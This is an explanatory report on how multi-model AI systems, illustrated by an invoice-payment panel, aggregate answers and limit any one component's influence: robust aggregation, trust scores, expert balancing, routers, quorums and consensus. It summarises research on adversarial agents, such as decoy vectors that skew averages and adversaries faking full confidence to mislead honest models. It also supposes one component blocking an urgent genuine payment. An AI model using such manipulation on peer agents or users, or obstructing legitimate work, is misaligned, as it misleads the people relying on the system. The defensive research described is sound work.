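For example, suppose four components estimate 10 hours, one estimates 20, and one of the five is bad. If the bad one estimated 20, the four honest components agree perfectly, so a robust rule has to answer 10. If the bad one estimated 10, the honest average is 12.5 and the honest variance is 18.75, but the rule must still answer 10 because its input is the same five numbers. Its squared error is then 6.25, a third of the variance. The formula gives the same figure, 1/(5 − 2).

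With two bad components out of five, the bound rises from a third of the variance to twice the variance. With two out of nine, it is 0.4 times the variance, so adding components helps if the number of bad ones stays the same. Close agreement among the honest components also helps, because a bad component's output must then fall within a narrower range to blend in with theirs. Two bad inputs out of five cannot move the median without limit, but they can still do considerable harm when the honest components disagree widely.

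Correlated errors weaken this protection too. If C, D and E make the same mistake, the median reflects that mistake, and a trimmed mean may discard the correct outputs.

### Outputs that cannot be ordered

Medians and trimmed means need outputs that can be put in order, and many language model outputs can't be. For example, if the components classify a suspicious invoice as a duplicate, a forgery or a pricing error, none of these categories falls between the other two.

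When components choose among categories, a plain or weighted vote is the natural replacement. No vote can be extreme in the way the 1,000-hour estimate is, because a component can vote for an option only once. Switching its vote from one option to another changes the gap between them by at most two votes, or twice its weight in a weighted vote. A weight cap therefore works better for categories than for unlimited numbers.

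A system can convert each text answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers have vectors close together. The method in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) chooses one of the components' answers by combining a weighted average of the vectors with a measure of similarity. Blanchard and colleagues show that two bad components can defeat a simpler rule that picks the answer nearest to the average. One sends a vector so remote that it pulls the average far from the honest answers. The other sends an answer at the new average, which the system then selects as the nearest. Scaling all vectors to the same length would limit how far the first component could pull the average.

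Their repair, called Krum, ignores remote vectors. Suppose there are n components, of which up to f may be bad. For each answer, Krum adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other answers, then picks the answer with the lowest total. A distant decoy is not among the nearest neighbours of any honest answer, so it no longer affects the comparison between them. Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so five components can tolerate only one bad one, whereas a median of numbers tolerates two. Krum also favours the typical answer, so it would reject a correct outlier just as trimming does. Bareilles and colleagues report that practitioners prefer a variant, MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring vectors. Averaging suits model training but not text, because the average of several answers' vectors is not itself a readable answer.

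A correct outlier has a better chance when the system judges the quality of answers, because it can win if most evaluators recognise its quality. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025), one group of models writes answers and another group scores them. Each evaluator gives an answer between 0 and 20 points on each of five criteria, covering its facts, its logic and how well it follows the question and instructions. The system combines the evaluators' scores by their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the score vectors, and picks the answer with the best combined score. The geometric median extends the ordinary median from single numbers to vectors and gives the same protection against a minority of bad evaluators.

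Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, object that such a filter is brittle when the evaluators' scores vary widely, which fits the bound described above. In their method, each component scores its own answer and those it receives, discards up to F of the answers that score below its own, starting with the worst, and revises its answer using the rest. This trimming is one-sided, so a component keeps an unusual answer if it scores that answer at least as high as its own.

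They compared this with an earlier method that trusts each component's stated confidence. Four copies of GPT-5.6-sol worked on competition mathematics problems alongside three adversaries, which gave a weaker model's answers and claimed complete confidence. After six rounds, the majority of the honest components was right on 93.3% of problems with the new method and 10.0% with the old one. The large difference mostly shows the danger of letting components report their own reliability. All four honest components had been right on every problem before the discussion, so skipping it would have given better results than either method.

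The method was more useful when the honest components had something to learn. In groups with four copies of Qwen3-4B, two of a weaker Qwen model and one adversary, the stronger copies' accuracy on another set of mathematics problems rose from about 68% to 71% or 72%, and the weaker copies' accuracy rose from about 43% to between 55% and 60%. However, seven components need 91 model calls for six rounds, compared with seven for a single round of independent answers. The method also depends on the readers' judgment. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident component may give correct answers low scores, discard them and remain wrong.

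Plans are harder still, because their parts depend on one another. Taking a median or a vote on each field of a plan separately can produce a plan that no component would support. Suppose the company has 100 to spend on overdue invoices, and three components each want to give all of it to a different supplier. Each supplier has proposals of 100, 0 and 0, with a median of 0, so the combined plan pays nobody. Choosing among complete plans, by a vote or by evaluators' scores, avoids this. Anand and Pappas name agreement on plans and structured decisions as the next step for their work. So far, the evidence for trimming comes mainly from numbers and from questions with one correct answer.

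## Influence that is earned in use or balanced in training

A fixed cap, a median or a trimmed mean does not use what the company has learned about its components since choosing the rule. Adaptive mechanisms use that information. Earned influence changes how much a component counts in each decision, based on how well it did on earlier ones. Balanced routing changes how often a router picks each component, usually during training.

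### Weights that follow the record

Suppose each of the five components on the payment panel states a probability that an invoice is genuine, and the panel's probability is their weighted average. When the company learns whether an invoice was genuine, it multiplies each component's weight by the probability that component gave to the true answer, then rescales the weights to add up to one. This is a special case of the multiplicative weight update, which multiplies weight wᵢ by e^(−ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is the component's loss on the case and η sets how quickly the weights react. The payment rule uses η = 1 and takes the loss to be the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer.

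With this loss, a panel of N components does almost as well as its best member. Its total loss is at most ln N higher, however many cases it handles, as Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) note. If the weights start equal, the probability that the panel gives to the whole series of true answers is the average of the five components' probabilities for that series, so it is at least a fifth of A's. Total loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so the panel's is at most ln 5, or about 1.61, higher than A's.

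The guarantee concerns accuracy, and the method achieves it by letting the best component take over. Suppose A always gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 and each of the others gives it 0.6. A's weight rises from 20% to 94% after ten invoices and to 99.9% after twenty. Then suppliers change how they bill, and A gives the true answer a probability of only 0.3. A's weight now halves relative to the others' with each invoice, but the longer A was reliable, the longer its weight takes to fall below 50%. It takes ten invoices after twenty good ones, and would take 57 after a hundred.

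Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed a remedy called fixed share. After each ordinary update, every component gives up a fraction α of its weight, which the other components share equally. With n components, the new weight is

(1 − α)wᵢ + α(1 − wᵢ)/(n − 1).

A component whose weight has dropped to zero gets α/(n − 1) back, because the others' weights add up to one. This is the minimum weight for every component, provided α isn't so large that it reverses the ranking. With five components and α = 0.05, the rule keeps each component's weight between 1.25% and 95%. The table applies the rule to the same example.

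| Good invoices so far | A's weight, no sharing | A's weight, fixed share | Bad invoices until A is below 50%, no sharing | Bad invoices until A is below 50%, fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 80% | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 85% | 10 | 3 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 85% | 57 | 3 |

The minimum weight is small, but it makes recovery much faster because the other models no longer have to start from almost nothing. Fixed share shortens A's dominance but doesn't prevent it. At a weight of 85%, A still decides nearly every invoice. A company that also wants to limit A's influence on each invoice would need to add a cap.

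Herbster and Warmuth's guarantee compares the panel with the best sequence of components, such as A for the first hundred invoices and C afterwards. If no single loss exceeds one, one of their algorithms has an extra loss of order k log n + k log(L/k), where k is the number of changes in the sequence and L is its total loss. This bound does not depend on the number of invoices, so it does not grow during a long period in which the sequence neither changes nor adds loss.

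The company still has to choose α, based on a guess about how often the best component changes. A value of 0.05 suits a change about once every twenty invoices. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* describes a way to tune α automatically. The memory this needs grows with the number of components times the number of cases, but it is trivial for five components and a few thousand invoices.

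A harder problem is that every update requires knowing the correct answer. The company may discover a fraud months after paying the invoice, or never. Until then, the weights reflect only the invoices whose outcomes are known, and these may be the easy ones.

### A limit on the damage a newcomer can do

With multiplicative updates, every component starts with a full share of influence. That is risky if someone can add components freely, as on a website where anyone can open several accounts and rate products. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a mechanism for such sites called the influence limiter, in which a newcomer starts with almost no influence and earns more by being helpful.

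The limiter processes ratings in the order they arrive and records how far each one moved the site's prediction for a particular user. If that user later rates the product, the limiter checks whether the move made the prediction better or worse. On the next product, it scales down the rater's influence so that the rater can do no more harm than the net good it has done so far, plus a small allowance c/n. Each account can therefore do at most c/n of net harm over its lifetime, and an attacker with n accounts can do at most c.

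Suppose the company adds a sixth component, F, and measures harm by the squared error of the panel's score, where 1 is correct for a genuine invoice and 0 for a fraud. F's allowance is 0.01. The other five components give an invoice a score of 0.6. Without a limit, F would raise it to 1. If the invoice is a fraud, raising the score by d increases the squared error by (0.6 + d)² − 0.36. This increase stays within 0.01 only if d is at most 0.008, so F can raise the score only to 0.608.

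If the invoice turns out to be genuine, F has reduced the squared error by about 0.0066, and its limit for the next invoice rises to about 0.0166. If this keeps happening, the limit grows by about two-thirds each time at first, and after ten such invoices F can move the score all the way from 0.6 to 1. With an allowance ten times smaller, this takes only 15 invoices, because the limit grows exponentially. Stricter protection therefore delays an honest newcomer only slightly. Resnick and Sami prove that the total information the limiter discards from an honest rater grows only with the logarithm of n/c.

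They also prove that no other method can do fundamentally better. A well-informed rater and a random guesser look much the same until they have rated many products, so any method that restrains the guesser must also restrain the informed rater. No useful system can therefore withstand an attacker with unlimited accounts. The company is better placed than a website here because it decides which models join the panel.

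The limiter bounds a component's net harm over all cases, so a component with a long helpful record can still do a lot of damage in a single case. On a payment panel, the company should at least multiply each error by the invoice's value, or help on many small invoices would offset harm on a large one. The limiter also counts only the immediate change in the prediction. Resnick and Sami name indirect effects as a problem for future work, but these can be the main effects in a discussion, since F may barely change the score directly but persuade B through E to change theirs.

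### Trust scores in groups of language models

Abedini and colleagues tested earned influence during deliberation, using the groups described in the section on what dominance means. One component in each group defended a wrong answer to every question. The system's owner compared each component's first answer, given before it had read any others, with a known correct answer and turned the results into trust scores. (The section on hidden central control discusses who keeps such scores.)

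The researchers tried two ways of setting the scores against this attacker. In the warm-up version, every component answered ten extra questions, and its score was the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gave 0.64 and 50% gave 0.25. The scores then stayed fixed. In the sparse version, every component started at 0.5, and the owner updated the scores on a random 20% of the main questions.

The owner wrote the scores next to the messages that each component read, with instructions to rank the others by trust and follow the answer with the most trusted support, even if a simple majority favored another. Because the scores did not multiply anything directly, the scheme works only as well as the models follow those instructions.

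The table shows how often the bad component misled the others, measured as the share of honest components' answers that went from right to wrong over ten rounds of discussion. It includes only questions that all the honest components got right at the end when no bad component was present. Each figure is an average over two sets of questions and three patterns of communication.

| Model | No trust scores | Sparse updates only | Warm-up only |
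|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% |

The warm-up at least halved the rate for every model. Abedini and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all models, but their figures show that sparse updates helped four of the five and made MiniMax-M2.5 worse. This could be due to chance, or the scores may have started out equal and changed slowly, so that for a while the components followed scores that barely reflected which of them were reliable.

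The task was easier than the one a company would face. Ten warm-up questions are enough to expose a component that gets every question wrong, since it scores zero, but too few to rank honest components. A component that is right 80% of the time has about a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right, which would cut its trust score from 0.64 to 0.36 or less. Ten general questions would also miss a component that fails only on one type of contract.

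Trust scores that stay frozen after a warm-up can be abused, and in these experiments continuing to update them recovered much of the loss. Continued updating also matters for honest components, as in fixed share, because their competence can change.

### How a router collapses onto a few experts

Balanced routing comes from the design of individual language models. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks one or a few of them for each token. The model can then have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. Experts are parts of one model and don't make separate judgments about a case such as an invoice, but a few of them can crowd out the rest, much as one component can dominate a multi-model system.

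The process starts with a small difference. Suppose two experts are equally untrained, and the router happens to score the first at 0.51 and the second at 0.49 for a typical token. If the router picks the expert with the higher score, nearly every token goes to the first. Training on a token improves only the experts that handled it, so only the first expert gets better, which makes it the better choice for later tokens. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a few experts that dominate the layer while the other parameters go to waste.

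The router's training makes this imbalance worse. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) explains that a router without a balancing term learns only from the experts it selected. It gets no direct evidence about how well a neglected expert would have done. Imbalance also slows the system, because engineers usually place experts on different chips and the whole system waits for the busiest one.

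Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, discourage collapse with a penalty that they add to the model's ordinary training loss. For N experts it is

α · N · (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + ... + f_N P_N),

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in the batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives to expert i. With four experts and perfectly even routing, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 0.25, and the expression after α equals 1. Suppose instead that the first expert gets 70% of the tokens and the others 10% each, while the average probabilities are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The expression rises to 4 × (0.28 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02) = 1.36.

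Training cannot adjust fᵢ directly, because a token either goes to an expert or doesn't. It can adjust Pᵢ, and the penalty pushes each Pᵢ down in proportion to fᵢ. In the example, the push against the first expert is seven times as strong as against any other. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main training.

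Their model also limits the number of tokens an expert can process to an even share multiplied by a capacity factor. For a batch of 800 tokens, four experts and a factor of 1.25, each expert takes at most 250. If 560 tokens go to the first expert, 310 of them skip the layer. With the penalty in place, typically less than 1% of tokens skipped it.

The penalty's drawback is that it gives the model a second goal. If α is too small, the load stays uneven, and if it is too large, the model predicts text less well. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) avoids the penalty by giving each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts. After each batch, the bias falls by 0.001 for every expert that received more than its even share of tokens and rises by 0.001 for every expert that received less.

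Suppose a token scores 0.520 for an overloaded expert and 0.517 for an underused one, and both biases start at zero. After one batch, the adjusted scores are 0.519 and 0.518, so the token still goes to the first expert. After two, they are 0.518 and 0.519, so it goes to the second. The layer then multiplies the second expert's output by its original score of 0.517, not by 0.519, because the bias is used only to choose the expert.

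In a test with a one-billion-parameter model, the busiest expert had 72% more than its even share with the penalty and 4% more with the bias. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was slightly lower with the bias, at 9.50 compared with 9.56 for the penalty. Results for a three-billion-parameter model were similar.

Another approach lets each expert choose an equal number of tokens, which guarantees perfect balance. But Wang, Gao and colleagues point out that whether an expert picks a token depends on the other tokens in the text, including later ones, so the model can pick up hints during training about the words it is supposed to predict.

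### What balancing costs in specialisation

Using experts evenly can conflict with letting them specialise. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes a conflict between the hardware, which runs best with an even load, and the model, which may need an uneven one. If half of the training text is English, for instance, the experts that are good at English should probably do more than an even share of the work.

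The conflict depends largely on how many tokens the system balances over. Qiu and colleagues found that common training software applied the penalty within small batches, often only a few passages of text. If all the passages were computer code, the penalty still pushed the router to spread their tokens evenly over the experts, so none could specialise in code. The researchers instead counted tokens across the global batch, which held hundreds of passages on many subjects. An expert could then handle most of the code as long as others handled most of the law or literature.

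For a model with 43 billion parameters, balancing over 128 passages instead of 8 raised the score on school mathematics problems from 42.1% to 46.3% and on a broad test of knowledge from 55.0% to 57.3%. Specialisation by subject became clearly visible only with the wider balancing. To check whether averaging over more tokens helped only by making the counts less noisy, the researchers also tried a small batch of tokens drawn at random from the whole global batch. It did almost as well as the full count, so the benefit came from the variety of text.

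Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, measured the trade-off more directly. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, so that it was clear which tokens belonged together. They counted an expert as specialised if most of its tokens came from one language. They tested 98 configurations, varying the balancing method, its strength and the number of passages it covered.

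When the system balanced each passage separately, weaker balancing gave more specialisation but less even use, in a nearly linear trade-off. Balancing over more passages allowed both more specialisation and more even use. The choice of method mattered much less than the number of passages, and the penalty and the bias did about equally well when that number was the same. This casts some doubt on the advantage that Wang, Gao and colleagues reported for the bias. A strict limit on the tokens per expert prevented specialisation, as expected, because it applies to each small batch.

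Falke and colleagues then trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on ordinary training text. Balancing over 4, 16 or 64 passages led to almost identical use of the experts, but balancing over more passages made the models better at predicting text, especially mathematical and scientific text. Uniform use alone is therefore a poor sign of a good router. The eight-language experiment favoured balancing because the languages made up equal parts of the text, so a router could balance its experts perfectly and still specialise them perfectly.

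Developers have largely adopted these methods. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 uses the penalty over the global batch, and DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL use the bias. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) adds training terms that reward specialisation and reports that they preserve balance as long as the ordinary penalty is kept. Balance may matter less later in training. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) cites an analysis of published models in which the load first evens out, specialisation then stabilises, and some balance is finally traded for quality. This makes sense if the main danger is early collapse, before the neglected experts have learned anything.

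The same choice would arise if the payment company's router had to share invoices equally among the five components. If the split had to be equal every hour, a batch of construction invoices would force the router to send some to components that are bad at them. One component could handle construction and another travel if the split only had to be equal over a quarter.

### Equal use is not equal influence

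Balanced routing equalises how often the router uses each component. It doesn't limit a component's influence over any one decision, because whichever component receives an invoice still decides on it alone.

Balancing influence over a wide set of inputs lets components specialise, but it also lets one component dominate a whole category. If one component handles all the construction invoices, for example, the totals for the quarter look balanced, but a construction supplier's payments always depend on that component. Engineers training a mixture-of-experts model want this result, but a company worried about one component's blind spots may want to avoid it.

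The two quantities can also differ when the router uses several experts at once. Suppose a layer has two experts and uses both for every token, but always multiplies the first one's output by 0.9 and the second's by 0.1. Each handles half of the selections, so the load is even. The balancing penalty is 2 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1 before multiplying by α, the same as with weights of 0.5 each. With any number of equally loaded experts, the weights don't affect the penalty, because it depends only on the sum of the average probabilities, which is always one. The bias method doesn't correct the difference either, because it doesn't change the output weights.

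A balance layer for decisions would have to act on those output weights or on the votes of whole models. Earned influence acts on them, but does not tend to make them equal.

### Routers that choose among whole models

Collapse also occurs in routers that send each question to one of several complete language models. *LLMRank* (2025) reports that many routing methods end up sending most queries to the single best model at a given cost. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) studied this on RouterBench, a benchmark with 11 models, all now old. As they raised the spending limit per query, several routers sent nearly every query to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. A perfect router, which always chooses the cheapest model that will succeed, would use GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries.

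No real router could match that figure, because it depends on knowing the results in advance. But there was plenty of room to save money, since at least two models with different prices did equally well on 94.7% of the queries. Lai and colleagues then split each router's scores into a model's average score over all queries and the part that varied with the query. One router based on regression favoured the more expensive of two equally good models 97.6% of the time. It did so 98.6% of the time when using only the averages, and about half the time when using only the part that varied. The router had learned that GPT-4 is good in general, and this outweighed what it had learned about each query.

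Lai and colleagues propose a router that ranks models by expected quality and chooses the cheaper one only when the quality is about equal. This reduces overuse of the strongest model without making the router use weaker ones where they would do worse.

A router can also collapse onto the weakest model. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of the test queries from one set of general instructions. The trained routers learned to choose it almost every time, so they picked the right model for 79.3% of the queries without having learned anything from them. On medical questions, the collapsed router scored 39.2%, while a perfect choice among the models would have reached about 83%. The collapse lowered accuracy here, whereas the overuse of GPT-4 mainly cost money.

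Commercial routers have related problems. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six of them in 14 settings on 800 questions from 17 benchmarks. None did better than picking at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, with the odds set to match the router's cost. Microsoft's router fell 8.4 percentage points short in its balanced setting and 2.2 points short in its quality setting. The routers' choices had little to do with how hard a question was, and most routers sent nearly all the questions from a given benchmark to the same model.

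The exception was a router called Orca, which spread each benchmark's questions over dozens of models. It had the largest shortfall, 10.5 points, presumably because many of those models were worse value than the two in the random pair. Wang, White and colleagues built a router that does respond to difficulty, but it did no better than the random choice either. They conclude that a router has little left to gain when the two models are well chosen.

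These results weaken the case for balancing a router among models that are already trained. Inside a mixture-of-experts model, a neglected expert stays bad because it gets no training, so sending it work during training improves it. Components B to E do not get better at invoices when the router picks them, unless the company retrains them on the results. Using all the components equally would mostly send invoices to weaker ones.

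The company still has one reason to spread some of the work, which is that if every invoice goes to A, it stops learning how well the others do and would not notice if one of them became better. It could send 2% of invoices to one of the others at random, which would keep all the records current, much as fixed share keeps every weight above zero. If A is right 95% of the time and the others 70%, this would cause about five extra mistakes per thousand invoices. The company could avoid those mistakes by letting A decide and only recording the other component's answer, but it would then have to run two models on those invoices.

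## Quorums, vetoes and deadlock

The company can also limit A without measuring any component's competence. It can require a quorum, a minimum number of components that must approve an invoice before the company pays it. With a quorum of three out of five, A cannot release a payment unless two others agree. But if q of n components must approve, any n − q + 1 of them can block the payment by refusing. With a quorum of four out of five, two refusals are enough, and under unanimity every component has a veto.

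### How a quorum shifts power

*Voting or Consensus* compared rules that require more than 50%, more than 66% or all of the agents in a debate to agree. On a panel of five, the quorums would be three, four and five.

Suppose each of five components independently approves a genuine invoice with probability 0.7 and a fraudulent one with probability 0.3. Under a quorum of four, the company pays a genuine invoice if four or all five components approve it, which has probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.53. The company would pay 84% of genuine invoices under a quorum of three, but only 17% if approval had to be unanimous.

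Coleman's two powers show what happens to each component. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, gives the exact definitions. Of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of votes, let ω be the number that lead to action. Let ηᵢ be the number of these in which component i votes yes and the action would fail without it. Then

power to prevent action = ηᵢ / ω,

power to initiate action = ηᵢ / (2ⁿ − ω).

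The power to prevent is the share of successful votes that the component could have stopped by changing its vote. The power to initiate is the share of failed votes that it could have turned into successes. Coleman also measured the group's power to act as ω/2ⁿ.

| Quorum (of 5) | Genuine invoices paid | Frauds paid | Combinations (of 32) that lead to payment | Each component's power to prevent | Each component's power to initiate |
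|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 83% | 31 | 3% | 100% |
| 2 | 97% | 47% | 26 | 15% | 67% |
| 3 | 84% | 16% | 16 | 38% | 38% |
| 4 | 53% | 3% | 6 | 67% | 15% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.2% | 1 | 100% | 3% |

Under a simple majority, each component has equal power to initiate action and to prevent it. With a higher threshold, it has less power to initiate and more power to prevent. The Banzhaf index again does not show this difference, since it is 20% in every row.

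A component with only a veto is not a dictator, because it can block decisions but cannot pass them alone. Leech's example is the International Monetary Fund, whose voting system guarantees the United States a veto over certain important decisions but not the power to pass them by itself.

Several vetoes can leave a group almost unable to act. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, found that the structure of the United Nations Security Council had nearly immobilised it from the start, and that enlarging it reduced its power further. A resolution originally needed 7 of 11 votes, including those of all five permanent members. Only 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of yes and no votes (2.8%) meet this condition. Since the enlargement, a resolution has needed 9 of 15 votes, including the same five, and 2.6% of combinations meet that condition.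 The Council passes more resolutions than these percentages suggest, partly because its members do not vote at random and partly because a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution.

The figures for the payment panel likewise assume independent votes. If the five components are copies that always vote alike, the panel pays 70% of genuine invoices and 30% of fraudulent ones whatever the quorum, so requiring unanimity neither stops more fraud nor blocks more genuine invoices.

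### The price of agreement

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's 1962 chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Econlib) considers how one member of a group would choose a quorum for many future decisions. A higher quorum reduces the harm the member expects from decisions others make against its interests. This harm falls to zero under unanimity, because the member can then refuse anything harmful. But a higher quorum also increases the effort needed to reach agreement, which rises very steeply near unanimity. The best quorum minimizes the sum of the expected harm and this effort.

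That point depends on the type of decision. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity for changes to their property rights, where a single bad decision could be very expensive.

Agreement becomes so much harder to reach because members bargain. If a group needs only a majority and one member asks for too much, the others can turn to someone else. Under unanimity they can't, so each member can hold out for most of the benefit. Buchanan and Tullock expect members' rewards to be "directly proportionate to their stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness". The components of a payment panel do not usually bargain over money, but a similar problem arises if they must keep discussing a case until they all agree. The others then have to move towards the answer of whichever component won't change its own. A company that adopts unanimity to stop A from dominating may therefore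 let the component least likely to change its answer decide the outcome.

Buchanan and Tullock point out in *The Costs of Decision-Making* (Econlib) that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only the time and effort of reaching a decision mattered. They consider a quorum of one, under which any member can commit the whole group, worse for the other members than a dictator. The payment panel fits this view, since a quorum of one pays 83% of frauds, whereas a single fixed component would pay 30%.

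The company can estimate its own best quorum from the table. Suppose nine in ten invoices are genuine. A quorum of three is cheapest if wrongly paying an invoice costs between about 4 and 21 times as much as wrongly holding one. A quorum of four is cheapest between 21 and 114 times, and unanimity is cheapest above that. This calculation leaves out the time spent on discussion, and including it would favour smaller quorums.

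### Adding vetoes

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term veto player for any person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) shows that adding a veto player can shrink the set of possible changes or leave it the same, but cannot enlarge it, because a change must be acceptable to every veto player.

Suppose the company pays its suppliers after 60 days and asks the panel whether to change this. Each component has an ideal number of days and accepts any change that brings the term closer to it. A's ideal is 30 days, so it accepts anything between 0 and 60. B's ideal is 50, so it accepts only terms between 40 and 60. If both have vetoes, any new term must be between 40 and 60 days. Giving a veto to C, whose ideal is 45, doesn't narrow this range, because C accepts everything between 30 and 60. Tsebelis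 calls such a player "absorbed". But if D, whose ideal is 70, also has a veto, no change is possible, because D accepts only terms between 60 and 80.

How much the veto players disagree can therefore matter more than how many there are. Two components with very different instructions could block more proposals than five with similar instructions.

Tsebelis gives the European Community as an example. An informal agreement had made unanimity the norm in its Council of Ministers, so every government was a veto player. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced voting by qualified majority, and within five years the Community had passed hundreds of laws and completed its single market. But the governments adopted the new rule because they wanted that market, so the rule was probably not the only cause of these changes.

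### When holding a payment does harm

For Tsebelis, whether stability is good or bad depends on whether the status quo is worth keeping. The same is true of a quorum for payments, which makes holding the money the default. This is reasonable if a delay costs only a little interest. But suppose a cold store's electricity supplier will cut off the power on Friday unless its invoice is paid. If four components approve the payment and E refuses, a unanimity rule lets E alone block it, and the stock spoils.

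With the probabilities in the table, exactly one component refuses on 36% of genuine invoices, so this would not be rare. Unanimity lets any component, including E, block or delay a payment, though none can force one alone, and here failing to pay is the harmful outcome.

The company could reverse the default for urgent invoices, paying each one unless four components agree to hold it. It would then pay 97% of genuine urgent invoices but also 47% of fraudulent ones, and a fraudster who knew the rule would mark every invoice as urgent. The company would therefore have to determine urgency from its own records rather than from the invoice.

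When a jury that must be unanimous cannot agree, the judge declares a mistrial, not an acquittal, as *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) notes. A payment system could likewise record "no quorum" separately from "rejected", so that staff know the panel has not found anything wrong with the invoice.

Some systems adopt one component's answer when the group fails to reach a decision. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes voting rules under which the first agent's solution wins if the group has not decided by the last round. This default can concentrate power in the first agent, even though the voting was supposed to share it.

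### Safety, liveness and a theorem about stalling

Computer scientists distinguish safety, which means that something bad never happens, from liveness, which means that something good eventually happens. For a panel that approves invoices, a safety property is that it never pays one without four approvals, and a liveness property is that it eventually pays or rejects every invoice. A panel that never decides anything satisfies the safety property but not the liveness property.

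*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this precise by treating a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If a run violates a safety property, there is an identifiable point after which no continuation can put it right. A liveness property has no such point, because every finite beginning of a run can continue in a way that satisfies it. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property.

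By these definitions, freedom from deadlock is a safety property, because a deadlocked system cannot recover. Finishing is a liveness property, so a system can be free of deadlock and still never finish. In a workflow from *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026), two models exchange diagnoses until they agree or reach a round limit. The workflow's design rules out deadlock but cannot guarantee that each model call will end.

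The best-known theorem about liveness is by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, published in 1985. It concerns a group of processes that must agree on one of two values, 0 or 1, under the following conditions:

- Each process is deterministic, so the same state and message always lead to the same next step.
- There is no limit on how slowly a process runs or how long a message takes, and the processes have no synchronised clocks.
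- The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, though possibly late and out of order.
- No process lies, but one may stop without warning, and the others cannot tell whether it has stopped or is merely slow.

If a protocol allows both values as outcomes and never lets two processes decide differently, then under these conditions it has at least one possible run in which no process ever decides.

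The proof first shows that some set of starting values leaves the outcome open. If every set fixed the outcome, changing one process's value at a time would lead from a set that produces 0 to a set that produces 1, so two sets that differ in only one process's value would produce different outcomes. But if that process stops at the start, the others have the same information in both cases and must reach the same outcome, which is a contradiction. The proof then shows that from any open position, the network can deliver the next message due, possibly after some others, and still leave the outcome open. Repeating this step forever gives a run without a decision.

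The theorem does not imply that such runs are likely. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of the processes are working at the start and none stops later. The theorem does not apply directly to a typical payment panel, because language models usually choose words partly at random and the program that collects the votes has a clock.

One difficulty that does carry over is telling whether a component that has not voted is broken or still working. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts endless reasoning as a failure, just like a crash. Its protocol guarantees an answer only if message delays eventually stay within some limit.

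### Can groups of language models agree?

Language models can fail to agree even when every message arrives on time. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and no reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent read the others' proposals and reasons, proposed a number, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run counted as a success if all the honest agents ended with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

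Of 600 runs with no adversaries, 41.6% succeeded. The success rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16. Groups of Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Mentioning that malicious agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Every group would agree immediately if each agent adopted the lowest number it saw in the first round. But the agents had no shared rule for choosing, so they could keep moving towards different numbers. This is presumably also why some of Anand and Pappas' groups failed without adversaries, until a filter narrowed the range of proposals each agent read.

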